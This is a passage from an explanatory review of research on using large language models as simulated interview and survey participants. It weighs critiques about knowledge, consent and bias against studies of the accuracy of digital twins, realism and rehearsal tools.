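More broadly, De Paoli objects that critics make metaphysical claims about what machines can understand when they should be testing whether the results are good enough. This is a fair challenge to Heidari's statement about nuance, which a test could refute, but it does not answer the argument about located knowledge, which does not depend on the model's answers being flawed.

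Couto Teixeira and two co-authors object in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (2025) that researchers cannot see how an LLM arrives at its output. De Paoli replies that people trust aeroplanes without understanding them. That may be good enough for analysis, where the researcher can compare the output with the data. But with a simulated participant, the researcher also cannot see where the data comes from, and Elliot could not interpret an answer without knowing whether it reflected a worker's view or a manager's.

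In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) defend generative AI as an aid to analysis under the researcher's close control, much like the software that qualitative researchers already use. This defence does not extend to simulated participants, and even counts against them. Researchers should control their analysis software but not what an interviewee thinks, and Sophia complained that the LLM let her control the interviewee's thinking.

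Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but does not think they justify rejecting all use of AI. Greenhalgh argues that the debate should instead be about epistemic authority, and should separate analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. This distinction is also useful for simulated participants. A researcher might take a question from a simulated interview and put it to real people, or might report the simulated answer as a finding. The objections about knowledge and displacement apply much more strongly to the second use.

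An answer can make a researcher think even if it is worthless as data. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, describes a study in which an AI system counted a pupil's anecdote as evidence for an argument. The human analysts had wrongly dismissed it, and the disagreement made them reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh has an interest in such stories because he runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research, but Nadia reconsidered her recruitment in much the same way. She would still have had to ask the people she had missed to find out what they thought.

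## The case for simulated participants and what later studies found

Defenders of simulated participants mostly propose using an LLM early in a study, when the researcher has draft questions and no data. A poor answer does little damage at that stage because the real interviews can correct it later, so their case doesn't require the LLM to have lived experience.

Perttu Hämäläinen, Mikke Tavast and Anton Kunnari made an early version of this case in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic HCI Research Data*, presented at CHI in 2023. They had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, answer open-ended questions about experiencing video games as art, and compared its answers with people's. They found the generated answers believable and thought such data could help researchers find ideas and pilot experiments, provided they checked any findings with real people. They also warned that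 paid survey participants could use the same models to fake their answers.

The argument depends heavily on recruitment costs, since a researcher who doesn't pilot on a simulation may run a tiny pilot or none. Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *InterviewPlayground* that many developers of AI interviewers (programs that conduct interviews) test them only in small pilots on a single subject, because human participants are expensive and slow to recruit. A researcher who can reach only five clinicians also won't want to waste an interview on a badly worded question.

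Defenders also hope to reach people who are hard to recruit, which is a bigger claim. A researcher who pilots questions on a simulated clinician still puts the improved versions to real clinicians, but one who can't find any clinicians would be relying on the simulation for the answers. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, similarly distinguish exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, from confirmatory research, which tests them. They set out what a researcher must assume to use simulations for either.

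### Agents built from two-hour interviews

The best-known evidence for the defenders comes from Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They simulated 1,052 people in the United States, basing each simulation on a two-hour interview with the person instead of a persona a few lines long. They then scored how well each simulation reproduced the person's answers to the General Social Survey (a long-running American opinion survey), results on a Big Five personality test, and choices in economic games.

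The agents scored 85% on the survey after Park and colleagues divided each agent's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. They made this adjustment because people contradict themselves when they retake a survey. If someone repeated 80 of 100 answers and the agent matched 68, the agent would score 85% rather than 68%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI clones of personalities, reports that agents given only demographic facts scored about 70% on the same measure.

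The evaluation did not test how the agents would talk in an interview. The 19 researchers in the study by Kapania and colleagues instead wrote short personas and judged the model's conversation, so both sets of results could be right. The agents' gain of about 15 points over using demographics alone also came from interviewing each person for two hours. The method could save researchers from going back to the same people with new questions, but someone still has to recruit and interview those people first.

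### Whether simulated interviewees sound real

Ivey and colleagues wanted to test AI interviewers without recruiting people every time, so they needed simulations that behaved like interviewees. They gave each simulated participant a brief persona and 200 generated memories, and set each one to low, medium or high on six traits, including talkativeness, memory and willingness to disclose sensitive things. For each question, the software retrieves the five memories that fit it best, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and an LLM uses them to write an answer.

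Three people experienced in qualitative research rated the realism of 100 interview excerpts, half with human participants and half with simulated ones. On a four-point scale, the simulated participants averaged 3.51 and the humans 3.34, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.28). A sample of this size could miss a modest gap, so the result doesn't show that the two are equally realistic. The humans were talking to an AI interviewer, which may have drawn stiffer answers than a person would.

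Even so, this weakens the objection that simulated answers lack palpability. The 19 researchers had used a model with a short persona and no memories, and that setup may have caused part of the blandness they noticed. But they weren't quite asking for realism, since a believable invented neighbourhood would have taught Sophia nothing about gig work.

The simulated participants also got their useful content from people. Only six of the 200 memories were about the research topic, and Ivey and colleagues based those on insights from published interview studies of obesity, Asian American politics and the use of generative AI at work. Each topic had 15 insights, distributed among 30 simulated participants. If a simulated participant reveals something true about living with obesity, researchers had already learned it from human interviewees. The design suits its purpose of testing whether an interviewer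 can draw out this information, but it cannot show that a simulation would produce a new finding.

To check the simulations, Ivey and colleagues ran 15 studies with 450 people, covering every combination of five AI interviewers and three topics. They compared each study with its simulated counterpart on 12 measures, such as the number of leading questions and the share of planned topics covered. The average correlation was 0.86, so interviewers that did well in simulation generally did well with people. Simulators with as few as 4 billion parameters reached 0.83, which suggests that the result depended more on the design than on a powerful model. The simulations had an advantage, because Ivey and colleagues had set the mix of traits using what the human participants reported about themselves.

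The correlations were weakest for how comfortable participants felt (0.60) and how they rated the experience overall (0.67). Reluctant humans often hid their discomfort from the interviewer and reported it afterwards, while reluctant simulations tended to state it during the interview. The interviewer then moved on, whereas it might have kept probing a person. So an LLM can decline a question if its designers set it up to, although the 19 researchers rarely saw this happen. But an interviewer tested only on simulations that state their discomfort could seem more considerate than it is.

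### Whether they help researchers prepare

*Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* tests piloting more directly, with a tool called Rehearsim. The tool builds participant profiles from published research, uses GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to play the participants, and groups their answers into themes that the researcher can trace back to individual replies. Twenty-one qualitative researchers tried it on their own interview plans, and 17 changed something in their plans.

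One researcher was studying how students choose food on the delivery app DoorDash. A simulated student's answer described how long a decision took when the student already knew what to eat, and the researcher realised she had assumed that every student already knew. She rewrote the question to compare different ordering situations. She then asked a simulated student about having no preference, and the answer included a complaint that the options all looked alike, so she added a question about frustrations with the app. The answers did not have to be accurate about real students, because the researcher could see the flaw in her question herself once an answer had drawn her attention to it.

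Nine of the 21 said that the simulation made interviewing too easy or left out its realistic difficulties. One found the answers so complete that she "hardly wanted to insert any follow-up questions", although in her experience real answers come out bit by bit. Another, who studied deaf and hard-of-hearing people, said the model's language was too advanced for him to practise rephrasing and clarifying. A vague question can go unnoticed in this kind of rehearsal because the model infers what the researcher meant. Ivey and colleagues designed some of their simulated participants to understand poorly or say little, which made them less accommodating, so the problem may be fixable.

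A second problem, which may be harder to fix, is that researchers may not know whether to trust a model's surprising answers. One researcher dismissed a surprising theme she would normally have explored because it came from an AI. Another asked how she could tell whether she or the AI was wrong when an answer challenged her beliefs. She thought it was "basically impossible to tell" in a new field. If researchers discount every surprise from a model, rehearsal will mostly help them with problems they can recognise on their own, like the assumption about food.

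The researchers rated their plans more highly after using Rehearsim, but these ratings are weak evidence of improvement. In 70 of 168 comparisons, a researcher's rating of an aspect of the plan changed even though two independent coders found no revision to that aspect. The study also had no comparison group, such as researchers who showed their questions to a colleague, and nobody tested whether the revised questions produced better interviews.

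### Whether they match particular people and groups

Most tests of accuracy use surveys, so they are only indirect evidence about interviews. A model could predict all of a driver's survey answers correctly and still produce nothing useful about a breakdown on a Saturday evening. But if a model wrongly predicts how someone feels about a policy, researchers have little reason to trust its explanation of why they feel that way.

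Of these tests, *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* (Wang and Siu, 2026) is the closest to interview research. Wang and Siu interviewed knowledge workers in depth about how they work, built an agent from each interview, and compared the agents' judgements of new AI product ideas with the workers' own. The agents reproduced the overall distribution of opinion but failed to match the individuals they were based on. That may be enough for a product team that wants to know how divided its customers will be, but it isn't enough for an interviewer who wants to understand why one customer hates the product.

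Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a simulation can score well while capturing little about individuals. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If people rate a policy 60 out of 100 on average and one person rates it 75, that person's deviation is 15. A model that predicts 60 for everyone will often be close, even though its predictions don't distinguish people who like the policy from those who don't.

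Across four datasets, the LLMs' predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in these deviations. One dataset tested digital twins, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes as LLMs given rich information about one person so that they mimic that person's behaviour. More information helped the twins, but not by much:

| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Variation in deviations explained |
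|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 2.19% |
| Full record from earlier surveys | 4.44% |

People's inconsistency doesn't account for the LLM's failure. In a related dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation was stable. The LLM explained only 5.28%. In all four datasets, predicting that each person would give the other participants' average answer was more accurate than using the LLM. That comparison slightly understates the LLM's usefulness, because a researcher with a new question has no human average to use, and the LLM's averages tracked the human ones fairly well (a correlation of 0.774 in the digital-twin data).

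Ahn and colleagues did not retest Park's agents, but they point out that Park and colleagues compared whole answers rather than deviations, so it remains unclear how much of the 85% reflects knowledge of the individual. The agents did better than the demographic versions, which suggests that at least some of it does.

Prolific, an online survey platform, tested whether interviews improve simulations of a whole population. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, its researchers surveyed 996 people in the United States on politics and consumer topics, and an AI moderator interviewed them. Simulating each person from demographics produced roughly three times the error of asking the model how the public would answer. Adding the interview transcripts halved the loss of variety but was no more accurate than asking the model about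 the public directly. Asking each simulated person for a set of probabilities instead of one answer cut the error by 35–48%, so the prompting caused part of the error. No method was as accurate as surveying a second group of people. Prolific has an interest in this result because it earns its money from surveys of real people, but the result agrees with what others have found.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center, 2026) also found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Laila and Esme had complained of something similar in the model's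 answers about Black creators. These errors are a serious problem for using simulations to reach people who are hard to recruit, since researchers would have no real answers to check the simulated ones against.

### How others have used the critique

*Simulacrum of Stories* received an honourable mention at CHI 2025. A year later Wang and Siu received the same award for their work on simulated customers, so the award is better read as a judgement of a paper's quality than of whether researchers should simulate participants. Heidari had already presented the study to machine-learning researchers in a 2024 talk, *Examining large language models as qualitative research participants*, at a NeurIPS conference workshop.

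Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of Kapania's paper. Ivey and colleagues cite it alongside Hämäläinen's as work on predicting what a human participant would say, then explain that they are doing something else. That is an odd description, since Kapania and colleagues mostly advise against the practice, and it doesn't address their arguments about knowledge and consent. The accuracy studies don't address those arguments either, because even perfectly accurate answers would not come from a person.

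Rehearsim's developers come closer to answering the critique. They accept that simulated answers cannot establish how real people would respond, and defend them only as material for preparing a study. They therefore concede the paper's main point about knowledge, but also give evidence for the use that most of the 19 researchers liked best. They do not address the objection about consent from the people whose writing was used to train the models.

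The critique has also proved useful for a problem it did not cover, in which human participants give a chatbot's answers as their own. In *Chatbots in Disguise*, Singh, Garofalo and colleagues (2025) describe interviews that their team at the research institute Data & Society held with people who supposedly used chatbots for their mental health. The interviewees spoke confidently but vaguely, and some details did not fit, such as a claimed American location that did not match the time of day on screen. After nearly 25 minutes, the researchers told one man that he would be paid no matter what he said. He admitted that he hardly used the tools, and said that people like him had ChatGPT play the kind of participant researchers wanted and then rehearsed its answers, with some reading them out word for word.

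Hämäläinen and his co-authors had feared much the same for questionnaires. Singh and colleagues, citing Kapania and her co-authors, call the man's use of ChatGPT a case of the surrogate effect. The term fits in that ChatGPT was standing in for people who do use chatbots this way. But here a gig worker used the technology to earn money, whereas Atanasoski and Vora wrote mainly about companies using it to hide such workers. The man could also drop the script once he felt safe, and he then spoke frankly about how people get into paid studies.

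Kapania and three of her four co-authors have since moved from criticising the practice to helping set rules for it. Agnew, Kapania, Fox and Heidari organised a workshop on standards and documentation for simulated research participants with Hope Schroeder of MIT and Marianne Aubin Le Quéré of Princeton. CHI 2026 scheduled the 90-minute session for 13 April. Its scope included replacing people in interviews and surveys, as well as milder uses before a study, such as training interviewers and testing questions. In the workshop description, the organisers list familiar risks, including bias, disempowering the people studied and "parroting researcher positions", but also say that use of these methods is increasing.
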